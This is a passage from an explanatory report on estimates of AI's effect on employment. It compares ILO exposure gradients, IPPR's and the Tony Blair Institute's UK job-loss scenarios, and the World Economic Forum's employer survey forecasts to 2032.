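| Bookkeeper | six at 0.8, four at 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.29 |
| Nurse | two at 0.8, eight at 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| Roofer | ten at 0.1 | 0.10 | 0 |

AI could do nearly everything the typist does, so little would be left for a person. The nurse could hand over a few tasks, such as writing up notes, and would keep the rest. The ILO's researchers sort occupations into six categories on this principle. Two are for jobs with little or no exposure. The other four, called gradients, run from Gradient 1, where exposure is low on average but varies widely between tasks, to Gradient 4, where average exposure is highest and varies little between tasks. *Disruption without Dividend* (Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler, 2026), an ILO working paper by one ILO researcher and two from the World Bank, interprets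 the two lower gradients as leaning towards augmentation and the highest as close to what other studies call automation risk.

The four gradients replaced a simpler division into jobs that AI would automate and jobs that it would augment. That division left over a large group that the ILO called "the big unknown". The effect on jobs in the middle is still uncertain, but the gradients show where those jobs are.

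There is some evidence that the spread of exposure across tasks matters. Gmyrek and colleagues cite a 2025 study of American online platform data, which found that demand for labour fell as the average exposure of workers' tasks rose, but increased with the spread. A possible weakness of the index is that it treats tasks as separate items. Murugan and colleagues note that two occupations with the same average can fare differently if the exposed tasks in one of them form a chain. AI saves much more time if it can enter the bookkeeper's receipts, match the payments, sort the expenses and write the monthly report in one run than if a person has to check the work after each step.

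### Results by country income

The ILO's three sets of results all show more exposure in richer countries. The table gives shares of employment.

| ILO figures, per cent of employment | High-income countries | Low-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 index, high potential for automation | 5.5 | 0.4 |
| 2025 index, some exposure | 34 | 11 |
| 2026 working paper, some exposure | 32 | 15 |

The share rises from 5.5 to 34 per cent because the 2023 figures include only jobs that AI could largely take over, while the later ones include all four gradients. The nearest equivalent to the 2023 figures in the newer index is its top gradient, which covers 3.3 per cent of workers worldwide, according to Párraga Pérez (2025) in *Generative AI and Jobs A Refined Global Index of Occupational Exposure*, a summary for a European Union website. The 2025 and 2026 results use the same index but different employment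 data. Gmyrek and colleagues used surveys with detailed records of individual workers from 50 countries, while the 2025 figures come from the ILO's global model. They are 25 per cent for upper-middle-income countries and 20 per cent for lower-middle-income ones.

The ILO's estimate for high-income countries is 34 per cent of jobs, while the IMF's for a similar group is 60 per cent. Both bodies find that richer countries are more exposed, because they have more office work. When Murugan and colleagues applied the ILO's index to 141 countries, average exposure on a scale from 0 to 1 ranged from 0.14 in Burundi to 0.37 in Luxembourg, which has a very large financial sector. The share of white-collar workers explained 91 per cent of the variation between countries.

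Gmyrek and colleagues found that this gradient by income comes mainly from jobs that AI could automate. Jobs that it could augment make up a similar share of employment in rich and poor countries, but in low-income countries many people in these jobs are not online, which limits the potential benefit. People in jobs that AI could automate are mostly office workers, and most of them are online even in low-income countries. In an earlier study of Latin America and the Caribbean, the researchers found that nearly half of the jobs that could benefit from generative AI lacked the necessary digital tools. Poorer countries may therefore lose jobs to AI before they see its gains.

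The jobs at risk in poorer countries are few but important, because office jobs are among the best available there. In today's rich countries, clerical work gave many people, especially women, a way into secure employment. If AI takes over that work first, workers in poorer countries may never get the same chance.

The same paper also gives a reason to think the estimated share of exposed jobs in poor countries is too high. The index assumes that workers everywhere do the same tasks as Polish workers in the same occupation, much as the IMF's index assumes they do the same tasks as Americans. Gmyrek and colleagues compared the index with skills surveys from 46 countries and found that workers in developing countries do far fewer non-routine analytical tasks, even in occupations that the index rates as highly exposed. Lewandowski and colleagues had found something similar with the index behind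 the IMF's figures. In low-income countries, then, AI probably affects a smaller share of jobs than the ILO's 11 or 15 per cent, but a slow internet connection gives little protection to workers who do have exposed office jobs.

### Results by sex

Women are more exposed than men in every version of the ILO's results. In the 2023 index, 8.5 per cent of women's jobs in high-income countries had high potential for automation, compared with 3.9 per cent of men's. In the 2025 index, 9.6 per cent of women's jobs in those countries were in the top gradient, compared with 3.5 per cent of men's. ITPro's *Women are three times more likely to lose jobs to AI* presented that ratio as a prediction. The ratio applies only to the top gradient in high-income countries, and the index does not estimate how many of those jobs will be lost.

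In March 2026 the ILO announced a brief that gave a different ratio, with female-dominated occupations almost twice as likely as male-dominated ones to be exposed to generative AI. Diversity UK's *Women face greater risks from generative AI, warns ILO report* gives the shares as 29 per cent and 16 per cent. These are shares of occupations, so an occupation with a few thousand workers counts as much as one with millions, and they can't be compared directly with the shares of jobs from 2023 and 2025.

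The brief's country results are easier to interpret. According to Manila Bulletin's *ILO* (2026), women were more exposed than men in 88 per cent of the countries analysed, and in several, including the Philippines, generative AI could affect more than 40 per cent of women's jobs. Murugan and colleagues, using the ILO's index with broader occupational groups, found women more exposed in 126 of 138 countries. The exceptions include Pakistan and, as in the IMF's results, India. They attribute most of the gap to women's concentration in white-collar and sales work.

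### Estimates of AI that keeps improving

Critics can object that all these figures understate the future risk to jobs, because they are based on AI's abilities at the time of each estimate. Earlier estimates support this objection. In 2013, Frey and Osborne thought it unlikely that machines would take over highly creative occupations in the following decades, and noted that chat programs had so far failed to convince judges that they were human. Generative AI now writes, draws and holds conversations, and del Rio-Chanona and colleagues conclude that it has begun to overcome these obstacles. The OECD's 2016 and 2018 estimates relied on Frey and Osborne's assumptions, so they probably understate the risk to professionals.

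Over a decade, progress in AI shifted the jobs that seemed most exposed from low-paid to better-paid work. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared seven exposure measures with the median pay of American occupations. Frey and Osborne's scores have a correlation of −0.56 with pay, while the ILO's 2023 scores have a correlation of 0.28, and a widely used measure based on ratings by people and by GPT-4 has one of 0.42.

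The newer measures also become outdated. *Who Counts as Exposed?* points out that the common benchmark consists of GPT-4's judgements from 2023, and that current systems can use browsers and other software to do multi-step work under human direction. The ILO's 2025 scores predate many of these systems and reflect what workers and experts thought generative AI could do.

Improvements in AI would also change what the ILO's gradients mean for a worker. The imaginary bookkeeper has a mean of 0.56 and a spread of 0.29, which suggests a job that AI would partly augment. Suppose AI becomes able to question the owner about odd payments and to advise on a loan, and both scores rise from 0.2 to 0.8. The mean is then 0.68 and the spread 0.24. If the last two tasks follow, the mean is 0.8 and the spread is zero, as in a job that AI could automate altogether, even though the bookkeeper's work has not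 changed. The ILO's expectation that AI will transform most exposed jobs without replacing them therefore applies to the AI its raters had in mind, and it needs checking each time AI improves.

The usual reply is that firms are slow to adopt what is technically possible. Arntz and colleagues pointed to a 2015 survey in which only 18 per cent of German firms had heard of "Industrie 4.0", a government project to digitise industry, and 4 per cent had started or were about to start on it. They also noted that workers shift to tasks that machines don't do, which is how most jobs adjusted to computers. They cited an estimate that computerisation added a net 11.6 million jobs in 27 European countries between 1999 and 2010.

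More recent data on AI use give the ILO's index some support. Murugan and colleagues found that a country whose average exposure is 0.10 higher has about twelve times as much use of Anthropic's chatbot Claude per working-age person. The share of its working-age population using generative AI is also about 20 percentage points higher, according to Microsoft's figures. Yet the exposure scores added almost nothing to predictions of AI use once the researchers accounted for a country's income and its share of white-collar workers. The data also measure AI use rather than job losses, and an accountant who uses AI every day may be in no danger of losing her job.

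The objection and the reply can both be right, because the objection is about how much work AI could do and the reply is about how soon firms will use it. The reply is weaker than it was, however, because the slow start of Industrie 4.0 is a poor guide to how quickly employers will hand clerical work to AI. German manufacturers needed new machines, and staff trained to run them, before they could automate a factory. An office can use generative AI over an internet connection, and Gmyrek and colleagues found that most people in the jobs it could automate already have one, even in poor countries.

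## How did two British think tanks reach such different numbers of lost jobs?

The ILO and the OECD estimate only how exposed jobs are, but two British think tanks also estimated job losses. In March 2024, IPPR published a worst case of 7.9 million lost jobs in the United Kingdom. The Tony Blair Institute's *The Impact of AI on the Labour Market*, published in November 2024, estimates one to three million over several decades. The former prime minister founded the institute, which advises governments.

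Both sets of figures imply that AI could save a little under a quarter of Britain's working time, equivalent to the work of nearly eight million people. In IPPR's worst case, employers turn all of that saving into job cuts. In the Tony Blair Institute's main case, they turn a quarter of it into job cuts, and the institute counts only private firms.

### How IPPR rated 22,000 tasks

Jung and Srinivasa Desikan (2024), in *Transformed by AI*, matched about 22,000 tasks from O\*NET to British occupations in the official Labour Force Survey. For each task, they asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, for a yes-or-no answer on whether a person using GPT-4 or something similar could do it at least 50 per cent faster. An occupation's exposure is the weighted share of its tasks that got a yes. They note that exposure would be significantly lower if they had counted only tasks that AI could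 fully automate.

They rated every task twice, once for "here and now" AI and once for "integrated" AI. Here and now AI meant software that people could already use in early 2024. Integrated AI meant a model no more capable than GPT-4 but connected to a firm's databases and other software, so that it could look up records, make bookings and place orders. Here and now AI could speed up 11 per cent of the hours worked in Britain, and integrated AI 59 per cent.

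| Task | Here and now AI | Integrated AI |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing director analyses sales trends | Yes | Yes |
| Personnel officer checks that the firm keeps to labour agreements | No | Yes |
| Secondary school teacher writes administrative reports on pupils | No | Yes |
| University lecturer leads a classroom discussion | No | No |
| Carpenter fits windows and floors | No | No |

The lecturer's "no" follows from GPT-4's instructions. For integrated AI, the researchers told it to answer no if a task involved authority, a lot of empathy or high stakes, or if the employer would first have to reorganise the work, for instance by installing cameras. The 59 per cent therefore excludes much of what teachers and doctors do. Jung and Srinivasa Desikan expect AI to take on that work only if social norms and regulations change.

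The rules for rating tasks leave room for judgement. Jung and Srinivasa Desikan describe ordering supplies for a restaurant kitchen as a job for integrated AI, provided that the staff log the stock in an app. Yet the prompt told GPT-4 to answer no wherever people would first have to start recording information. When the researchers rated a sample of tasks themselves, they agreed with GPT-4 on 87 per cent of the ratings for "here and now" AI but only 76 per cent of those for integrated AI. The 59 per cent figure for integrated AI is therefore the less reliable of the two, and IPPR's largest estimates of job losses are based on it.

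Most of the rise in exposure from 11 to 59 per cent is in office work. Integrating AI raises exposure from 13 to 78 per cent for organisational and strategic tasks, such as scheduling, and from 8 to 72 per cent for non-repetitive analysis, but only from 0 to 10 per cent for manual tasks. "Here and now" AI mainly affects people on low and medium pay, and personal assistants and other secretaries are the most exposed, at 69 per cent. Integrated AI also affects barristers and financial managers. Within the same kind of job, beginners are more exposed than experienced staff.

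### From exposed tasks to lost jobs

Jung and Srinivasa Desikan then worked out three scenarios for each kind of AI.

| IPPR scenario | Here and now AI: jobs lost | GDP gain | Integrated AI: jobs lost | GDP gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full displacement | 1.5 million | none | 7.9 million | none |
| Central | 545,000 | 3.1 per cent | 4.4 million | 6.3 per cent |
| Full augmentation | none | 4 per cent | none | 13.4 per cent |

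In all six cases, every employer uses AI wherever it can, and AI speeds up each exposed task by exactly 50 per cent. None of the cases is tied to a date. The top and bottom rows differ in how the time saved is used. Under full augmentation, everyone stays in work and produces more, and customers buy all of the extra output. Under full displacement, the country produces the same output with fewer people, and those who lose their jobs don't find new ones.

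IPPR's full displacement scenario does not eliminate every exposed job, though the press release's description of it, "all jobs at risk are replaced by AI", sounds as if it does. Jung and Srinivasa Desikan estimate that two-thirds of British jobs are highly exposed to integrated AI. In a workforce of 33 million that is about 22 million jobs, nearly three times the 7.9 million lost in the scenario.

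The 7.9 million is much closer to the working time that AI would save. A task done "50 per cent faster" might take half as long, or it might take two-thirds as long (if a person does it at one and a half times the old speed). With 59 per cent of hours exposed, these readings give:

0.59 × 1/2 × 33 million = 9.7 million workers

0.59 × 1/3 × 33 million = 6.5 million workers

IPPR's figure lies between them. The same calculation for "here and now" AI gives between 1.2 and 1.8 million workers, and IPPR's figure is 1.5 million. So the worst case converts all the saved hours into lost jobs, rather than removing every exposed job. Of the 1,000 imaginary bookkeepers whose job is 60 per cent exposed, all would lose their jobs under the press release's wording, but about 300 would under the full report's calculation.

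The 7.9 million figure therefore measures how much labour AI could save, expressed as a number of people. Jung and Srinivasa Desikan call the scenario extreme and "merely for illustrative purposes", and say that none of their scenarios is a prediction. IPPR told journalists that a "job apocalypse" was not inevitable, but that the worst case was "a real possibility" without government action. The trade publication HRreview ran the headline *AI 'apocalypse' puts 8 million jobs at risk*.

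But the figure isn't an upper limit on what AI could do, because the researchers based it on AI at the level of GPT-4. A later IPPR report, Powell and Jung's *Acceleration is not a strategy* (2026), describes Claude Opus 4.6 as the state of the art. That model has about an even chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled engineer nearly 12 hours. A speed-up of 50 per cent is a low estimate for such work.

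The central scenario assumes that occupations more than 40 per cent exposed to AI produce the same amount with fewer workers, while less exposed occupations keep all their workers and produce more. If AI halves the time that exposed tasks take, an occupation that is 41 per cent exposed loses about a fifth of its workers, and one that is 39 per cent exposed loses none. Treating highly exposed jobs differently makes some sense, since the ILO's researchers also take high exposure across nearly all of a job's tasks as a sign of replacement. But Jung and Srinivasa Desikan offer no evidence for setting the threshold at 40 per cent rather than 30 or 60, and moving it would change the estimate of 4.4 million lost jobs. The scenario is called "central" because it lies between two extremes, and it is not necessarily the most likely outcome.

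Jung and Srinivasa Desikan also asked where workers displaced in the central scenario might go. They matched each shrinking occupation with others at about the same level of seniority, based on how similar the written descriptions of their tasks were, counting only tasks that AI can't do. Many office workers would compete for other office jobs. The number of people moving into elementary administrative occupations would equal more than 75 per cent of the present staff, and for some hospitality jobs it would equal about 50 per cent. One of the most common moves would be from customer service into shop work, with 120,000 people making it.

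The researchers assumed that demand for these receiving jobs would not grow, so newcomers could find work in them only if wages fell or people shared the hours. This is hard to reconcile with the scenario's 6.3 per cent rise in GDP. Whoever received that extra income would presumably spend some of it on things that people make or do. Jung and Srinivasa Desikan describe this effect and credit it with keeping unemployment low after earlier waves of automation, but they leave it out of the calculation.

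### The policies that IPPR attaches to the scenarios

The same technology leads to 7.9 million lost jobs or none, depending on what employers do with the time they save, so Jung and Srinivasa Desikan want the government to influence that choice through a "job-centric industrial strategy".

Some of the measures would protect existing jobs. The government would "ringfence" certain tasks, keeping a person involved even where software could do the work. A doctor, for instance, would oversee a diagnosis and deliver it to the patient. The government would also end tax advantages for automation and might subsidise the use of AI to assist workers. Other measures would create work that AI does not threaten, in green industries and in understaffed services such as social care and mental health. If demand for labour still fell, the government could encourage shorter working hours, tax the gains from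 automation and extend social security, possibly as far as a universal basic income.

The scenarios support the general argument that employers' choices matter, but they do not test the policies. Jung and Srinivasa Desikan do not estimate how many jobs a ringfence or a subsidy would save, or how much it would reduce output. Their only figure for job creation is that green industry could add up to 725,000 jobs by 2030, about a sixth of the 4.4 million lost in the central scenario. Full augmentation also needs customers for 13 per cent more output, and rules about tasks cannot create that demand. The researchers concede that a country's demand for advertising copy may be limited.

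### IPPR's figures since 2024

In February 2025 IPPR published a higher percentage. AI could significantly transform or replace up to 70 per cent of the tasks in the "knowledge economy", according to *Revealed* (2025), its press release for Jung's *The New Politics of AI* (2025). The term means jobs done largely on a computer, such as project management and marketing.

The 70 per cent is a share of tasks in computer-based jobs alone, whereas the 59 per cent published less than a year earlier is a share of all working hours in Britain, including those of carers and bricklayers, so the two figures do not show a rise. IPPR again based its figure on an analysis of 22,000 tasks, and the 2024 report had already put exposure to integrated AI at 70 to 78 per cent for the three kinds of cognitive and organisational task. The announcement contained no new count of lost jobs.

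IPPR still cites its 2024 estimate of up to eight million lost jobs, but tends to leave out the assumptions behind it. In *Government’s AI Action Plan is a first step*, a comment on a government plan to spread the use of AI, the think tank's head of AI summed up the 2024 research as either eight million lost jobs and no GDP gain, or no lost jobs and a gain of up to £306 billion a year, omitting the central scenario. In May 2026, IPPR's *Overhaul worker rights to prevent AI-driven inequality* repeated that AI could "eventually" displace up to eight million jobs. That result was by then two years old and was for a model several generations out of date.

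That release announced IPPR's *Strike while AI is hot*, a report on workers' power over how employers use AI. It proposes a legal duty on employers to consult staff about AI, a levy to fund retraining and representation, and "portable benefits" that workers could take from job to job and spend on training or legal help. In a survey for the report, one in 25 workers said they had already lost a job because of AI, and one in five thought AI was making their job worse.

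One in 25 of the whole British workforce would be 1.3 million people, which is almost the worst case for "here and now" AI. The survey is too weak to support that estimate, because people often do not know why an employer let them go, and a freelancer who loses one client to a chatbot may count that as losing a job. It is better evidence of what workers believe than of how many jobs have gone.

IPPR's other 2026 publications warn about timing but give no new estimate. In April, IPPR's *Government risks ‘techlash’ unless it shows who benefits from AI* (2026) mentioned "significant labour market disruption expected in the next twelve months". Powell and Jung were more cautious in the report itself, writing that effects on the labour market were "beginning to show" and that economic predictions "vary wildly". Three months earlier, the UK government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact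 on the UK labour market* (2026) had found that there was not yet enough evidence to answer many of the questions that matter for policy. Powell's opinion piece *The Consequences Of Inaction On AI-Driven Job Loss Are Coming Into View* (2026) argued that ministers can't expect AI to be powerful enough to greatly boost the economy without also disrupting the labour market. The Tony Blair Institute's researchers would probably agree, but they expect much less disruption.

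### The Tony Blair Institute's scenarios

The Tony Blair Institute began much as IPPR had, with nearly 20,000 O\*NET tasks and a version of GPT-4. Its researchers rated about 200 tasks themselves, used them to adjust the model until its answers matched theirs, and then had it rate the rest. They asked for the time AI could save on each task, rather than a yes or no, and the kind of tool needed, from a free chatbot to a robot. They ignored savings from robots and other costly equipment in occupations where such equipment would save less than 10 per cent of working time, reasoning that no firm would pay for it.

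By this estimate, AI could help with about half of private-sector tasks but fully replace very few. It could save 22.9 per cent of working time in Britain and 23.8 per cent in the private sector, the equivalent of six million private-sector workers. The saving ranges by occupation from almost nothing for motorcycle mechanics to nearly 60 per cent for telemarketers. In the technical annex, also titled *The Impact of AI on the Labour Market*, Gorsky (2024) compared the estimates with the results of an experiment. The predicted savings for management analysts (24.7 per cent) and project managers (19.5 per cent) were very close to those measured in similar work.

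The researchers then built four scenarios that differ in how fast firms adopt AI, how many workers they lay off, and how soon new kinds of work appear.

| Tony Blair Institute scenario | Jobs displaced in total | Most redundancies in one year | Years until new tasks appear | Largest rise in unemployment | GDP gain by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tailwind (judged most likely) | 1.5 million | 100,000 | 5 | 340,000 | 11 per cent |
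| Jet stream | 1.5 million | 137,000 | 3 | 290,000 | 14 per cent |
| Whirlwind | 3 million | 274,000 | 10 | 1.5 million | 14 per cent |
| Breeze | 800,000 | 60,000 | 10 | 400,000 | 5 per cent |

In the tailwind scenario, 10 per cent of firms make effective use of AI by the early 2030s and 90 per cent by 2050. Large firms go first. Small firms follow some years later because they have to wait for suppliers to turn expensive custom systems into subscription products. Gorsky explains that redundancies follow the rollout, so a year with a twentieth of the adoption also has a twentieth of the redundancies. They peak around 2040 at close to 100,000 a year. British employers make about 450,000 people redundant in an average year, so a worker's risk of redundancy would rise by about a fifth at the peak.

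Displaced workers find new jobs in two ways. Higher productivity raises incomes and spending, and the researchers assume that each 1 per cent of extra productivity adds 0.57 per cent to the demand for labour a year later. After a delay, AI also leads to new products that need people to make them. In the tailwind scenario, these effects cancel the entire rise in unemployment by about 2045.

Under the first of these rules, the 8 per cent rise in productivity in the tailwind scenario would add about 4.6 per cent to the demand for labour. In a private workforce of 25 million, that is more than 1.1 million jobs, or about three-quarters of those displaced. The 0.57 comes from a 2019 study by Morén and Wändal of how employment responds to economic growth. Growth usually involves hiring, but growth that comes from needing fewer people for the same output may well create fewer jobs.

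Like IPPR, the institute gives advice that fits its expectations. It opposes attempts to hold the technology back, which it thinks would be ineffective and damaging. It wants the government to speed up adoption, improve retraining and financial support for people between jobs, and build a job-matching service that uses AI. It also wants contingency plans for a more radical outcome.

### The two estimates on one workforce

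IPPR's worst case equals about 24 per cent of a workforce of 33 million. The Tony Blair Institute's estimated time saving of 22.9 per cent, applied to the same workforce, would equal the working time of about 7.6 million people. Two further steps reduce that figure to the 1.5 million lost jobs in the institute's tailwind scenario.

| Step from one estimate to the other | Workers |
|---|---|
| IPPR's worst case for integrated AI | 7.9 million |
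| Use the Tony Blair Institute's time saving instead | 7.6 million |
| Count private-sector workers only | 6.0 million |
| Assume that a quarter of the saved time becomes job cuts | 1.5 million |

The last step, which divides the total by four, removes 4.5 million of the 6.4 million jobs that separate the two figures. It is the largest step in any order, because leaving out the public sector cuts the total by only about a fifth. The dispute about what AI can do accounts for almost none of the gap. For the 1,000 bookkeepers, whose saved time equals the work of 300 jobs, IPPR's worst case means 300 job losses and the tailwind scenario means 75, spread over the years firms take to adopt the software.

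The close agreement about time saved is weaker evidence than it looks. Both teams started from American job descriptions and had GPT-4 rate them after tuning its answers to match their own opinions, so both could be wrong in the same direction. They also measured slightly different things, as the institute included robots and other hardware while IPPR included only software that generates text, data and code.

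The assumption that a quarter of the saved time becomes job cuts therefore matters more than the task ratings. One of the Tony Blair Institute's two reasons for it is that other studies, including IPPR's *Transformed by AI*, found something similar. But the share is higher in IPPR's central scenarios. The 545,000 jobs lost to "here and now" AI are 36 per cent of the 1.5 million lost in the worst case, and the 4.4 million lost to "integrated" AI are 56 per cent of the 7.9 million lost in the worst case. If the institute had used 56 per cent, its total would be 3.3 million, more than in its whirlwind scenario.

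Its other reason is that firms cut staff by about this proportion when demand fell in past recessions. But a firm in a recession has good reason to keep trained staff, because it expects orders to return. A firm that has automated its invoicing does not expect to need invoice clerks again. It may keep them for a while to avoid redundancy pay, or move them to other work if the business is growing, but the recession figure is probably a low estimate of the eventual cuts.

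IPPR's worst case has the opposite fault, since it assumes that no firm finds other work for staff whose tasks AI takes over. Firms will very likely turn between a quarter and all of the time AI saves into job cuts, which on the Tony Blair Institute's private-sector figures means 1.5 to 6 million displaced jobs. Neither think tank has evidence that would narrow the range much.

### How quickly displaced workers find other jobs

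The figures are further apart for unemployment. In IPPR's worst case, all 7.9 million displaced workers stay out of work. In the tailwind scenario, AI never raises unemployment by more than 340,000, less than a twentieth of IPPR's number, because people find new jobs while others are still losing theirs.

The difference depends mainly on how long new kinds of work take to appear. Gorsky compared American productivity data with estimates of when new tasks appeared, and found that in the past the tasks lagged productivity by about ten years. But the tailwind scenario assumes a delay of five years, on the grounds that each new technology has spread faster than the last. Only the whirlwind and breeze scenarios keep the ten-year delay, and the Tony Blair Institute considers the whirlwind not particularly likely because AI would have to replace workers without creating new products. This understates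 the scenario's plausibility, since AI does create new products in it, as quickly as earlier technologies did.

In the whirlwind scenario, firms also adopt AI faster than in the tailwind and cut about twice as many jobs. At the peak, 1.5 million more people are unemployed, which would roughly double the number in Britain when the institute published its report and take it to a level last seen in the recession of the early 1990s.

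Jung and Srinivasa Desikan are more doubtful that displaced workers would find new jobs. They accept that past technologies eventually created work, but point out that the change usually took several decades, so children took up different trades from their parents and few people had to retrain in mid-career. Sometimes the recovery took far longer. When spinning and weaving moved from homes into factories, social norms kept British women from following the work, and women's share of employment did not return to its late eighteenth-century peak until the 1980s. The example shows that a large group can fail to find new work, but not that every displaced worker would, as in IPPR's worst case.

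### How quickly firms adopt AI

Faster adoption has little effect on the total number of jobs AI displaces, but it greatly increases the number lost each year. If firms adopted AI over five years instead of about two decades, the tailwind scenario's 1.5 million redundancies would average 300,000 a year, three times the peak annual rate in that scenario. More people would also be looking for work before the new jobs existed.

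IPPR put no dates on its scenarios, though Jung and Srinivasa Desikan thought that generative AI might transform knowledge work "within the matter of a few years". They contrasted this with steam engines, which took about 120 years to spread, and electricity, which took about 60. The Tony Blair Institute made a similar comparison and concluded that the effects of AI would probably come "within years, not decades". But in its main scenario, redundancies peak about 16 years after publication, partly because reorganising a firm around a chatbot takes longer than buying a subscription.

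Redundancy figures could also miss some of the jobs lost in a slow rollout. Jung and Srinivasa Desikan noted in 2023 that companies using AI tended to cut hiring more often than they laid people off, and gave the example of IBM, which paused hiring for back-office jobs that AI might do. If a clerk retires and is not replaced, nobody is made redundant, but there is one job fewer, and a school-leaver who would have taken it is still looking for work. Comparing 100,000 redundancies a year with the usual 450,000 leaves such people out.

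The institute also excluded any AI that could match people in all areas, because it thought this was some decades away. It cited a group of forecasters with good track records who, by its account, gave only a 12 per cent chance of such a system by 2043. Expert opinion has since moved towards earlier dates, and Powell and Jung quote a 2025 remark that even "long timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short". If AI becomes able to do whole jobs within the period of the scenarios, firms could save far more than a quarter of working time and would have less reason to find other work for the people they no longer need.

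## What does the World Economic Forum's employer survey predict?

The World Economic Forum asks employers about their plans, whereas the two British think tanks had to assume what employers would do with the time that AI saves. Since 2016 the Forum has surveyed large companies every two or three years for its *Future of Jobs* reports. In the sixth edition, published on 3 December 2026, employers expect a net gain of 89 million jobs by 2032 and attribute almost none of it to AI.

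### Who answers the survey

The World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2025* (2025) describes its survey method in full in an appendix. Chief executives and heads of personnel, training and strategy answered 38 questions between May and September 2024. Business schools, employers' associations and other partners sent the survey to leading companies in their countries. The Forum asked these partners to aim for companies with at least 500 employees. It received 1,043 responses from companies that together employed 14.1 million workers. The survey did not cover small firms or informal work.

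Each company chose up to five roles from a standard list for each of four groups: main roles it expected to grow, main roles it expected to shrink, main roles it expected to stay the same, and small but strategically important roles it expected to grow. It then estimated what share of its workforce each group made up, how much the growing and shrinking groups would change over five years, and which trends would cause those changes.

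### From company plans to millions of jobs

The Forum averages the answers for each role and multiplies the result by the number of people who do that job, according to ILO data. Suppose ten companies name bookkeeping clerks as a main role, and each has the same share of its staff in bookkeeping. Six expect to have 20 per cent fewer clerks, three expect no change and one expects 10 per cent more, so the average is a fall of 11 per cent.

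(6 × −20 + 3 × 0 + 1 × 10) ÷ 10 = −11 per cent

If the ILO counted 40 million such clerks worldwide, the forecast would be 4.4 million fewer, even though the ten companies might employ only a few hundred of them.

The ILO data had no breakdown by occupation for China, so for the 2025 edition the World Economic Forum assumed that China's mix of jobs matched the rest of the world's. This raised its count of employees from 2.18 billion to 2.76 billion. It had enough survey answers only for roles that employ 1.18 billion of them, so its forecast for "global" jobs covered fewer than half of the world's employees. Each worker in a surveyed company represented about 84 others. The Forum warned that its conclusions "should not be treated as comprehensive".

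The latest totals also cover only part of the world's employment. The Forum describes the gain of 89 million as 6 per cent of today's total employment, which implies a total of about 1.5 billion jobs, far fewer than the world has. CFi.CN's *WEF报告：AI虽剧烈颠覆就业 2032年仍将净增8900万岗位* (2026), a Chinese financial news summary, more accurately calls the gain 6 per cent of the employment covered.

### What employers expect by 2032

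The new edition draws on more than 1,500 employers with over 24 million workers in 55 economies. Six in ten expect AI to affect their company's growth, more than for any other trend. Employers also expect AI to be the largest single cause of both new and lost jobs, but the two nearly cancel out. *One in seven will be left behind despite 89m net new jobs* (Gibson, 2026) gives the figures as about 19 million jobs created and 18 million displaced. The unrounded difference is 0.4 million, less than half of one per cent of the total net gain. A headline from the news agency IANS nevertheless credited AI with all 217 million jobs that employers expect the five trends to create.

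Growing working-age populations add 11.2 million jobs, the most of any trend, though only 24 per cent of employers named this trend as important. Climate and energy trends add 10.1 million. A trend that few employers mention can have a large effect if those employers link it to very common jobs. More than 200 million people are farmworkers, so a 1 per cent rise in farm work adds over 2 million jobs. Employers also expect a 38 per cent rise in AI and machine learning specialists, but this adds far fewer jobs.

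The figure for AI also depends on how employers label the causes of change. If a supermarket replaces cashiers with self-service tills, its managers might attribute the change to AI, robots or wider digital access, which the 2025 edition counted as separate trends. In the new edition, all technology trends together add a net 23 million jobs, according to CFi.CN, and cybersecurity and digital infrastructure contribute heavily.

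| Largest gains by 2032 | Jobs | Largest losses by 2032 | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agricultural workers | +12 million | Cashiers | −11 million |
| Construction trades workers | +10 million | Stock-keeping clerks | −5 million |
| Nurses | +8 million | Administrative assistants | −5 million |

Some computing jobs are now among those expected to shrink fastest. THISDAYLIVE's *WEF* (2026), a report in a Nigerian newspaper, gives expected falls of 22 per cent for web developers and 16 per cent for software testers. These workers have better prospects of moving to a growing job than most people in shrinking ones, because their skills are close to those of full-stack engineers, who build both the visible and the hidden parts of a website. Employers expect the number of full-stack engineers to grow quickly. The survey includes no job similar to a cashier's that employers expect to grow. About six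 in ten of the routes from a shrinking job to a growing one lead into a different field.

The other widely reported figure is that 14 in 100 workers worldwide are unlikely to get the training they need. Employers think that 64 in 100 will need training by 2032, and that companies will train 31 of these for their current jobs and 19 for different ones. In the 2025 edition, 59 needed training and 11 were expected to miss out. THISDAYLIVE misreports the new figure as 14 per cent of those who need training. It is 14 per cent of all workers, or about 22 per cent of those who need training.

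The Forum's summary describes these people as at risk of "being left behind", and Gibson's headline omits the "risk". But employers were estimating whom they would train, so the 14 are not a count of people who will lose their jobs. A worker who misses out on training may keep the same job, find another or learn without an employer's help. Companies may expect to leave these workers out partly because of cost, since over half think training takes at least six months to pay for itself.

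Gibson also reports that nearly six in ten employers plan to redesign jobs, half plan to help staff move out of shrinking roles, and a quarter expect to increase permanent hiring. About half expect to have more staff by 2032. These answers are weaker evidence than the sizes of the roles employers expect to cut, because executives have reason to mention redesign before redundancies when an outside organisation asks about their plans.

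### Four editions side by side

| Edition | Forecast for | Employers | Economies | Jobs covered | Created | Displaced | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2025 | nearly 300 | 26 | – | 97 million | 85 million | +12 million |
| 2023 | 2027 | 803 | 45 | 673 million | 69 million | 83 million | −14 million |
| 2025 | 2030 | 1,043 | 55 | 1.18 billion | 170 million | 92 million | +78 million |
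| 2027 | 2032 | over 1,500 | 55 | about 1.5 billion | 217 million | 128 million | +89 million |

*The labour market is harnessing the power of technology*, an article in the magazine of the Russian petrochemical company SIBUR, gives the size of the 2020 survey. The last figure for jobs covered follows from the 6 per cent above.

The number of jobs that employers expect to be created or displaced rose from 152 million in the 2023 edition to 262 million and then 345 million in later editions, mostly because the Forum covers more jobs. As a share of the jobs covered, the total was 23 per cent in the 2023 edition, then 22 per cent, then about 23 per cent. Employers therefore expect about as much upheaval now as they did in 2023, when ChatGPT was a few months old.

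Employers now expect AI to both create and displace more jobs than they did in the 2025 edition. They then expected AI and information processing to create 11 million jobs and displace 9 million. Both figures have since nearly doubled, while the survey's coverage has grown by only about a quarter. The expected net gain has shrunk from 2 million jobs to 0.4 million, so a fairly small error in either the creation or the displacement forecast would turn it into a loss.

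### Why the 2023 edition forecast a net loss

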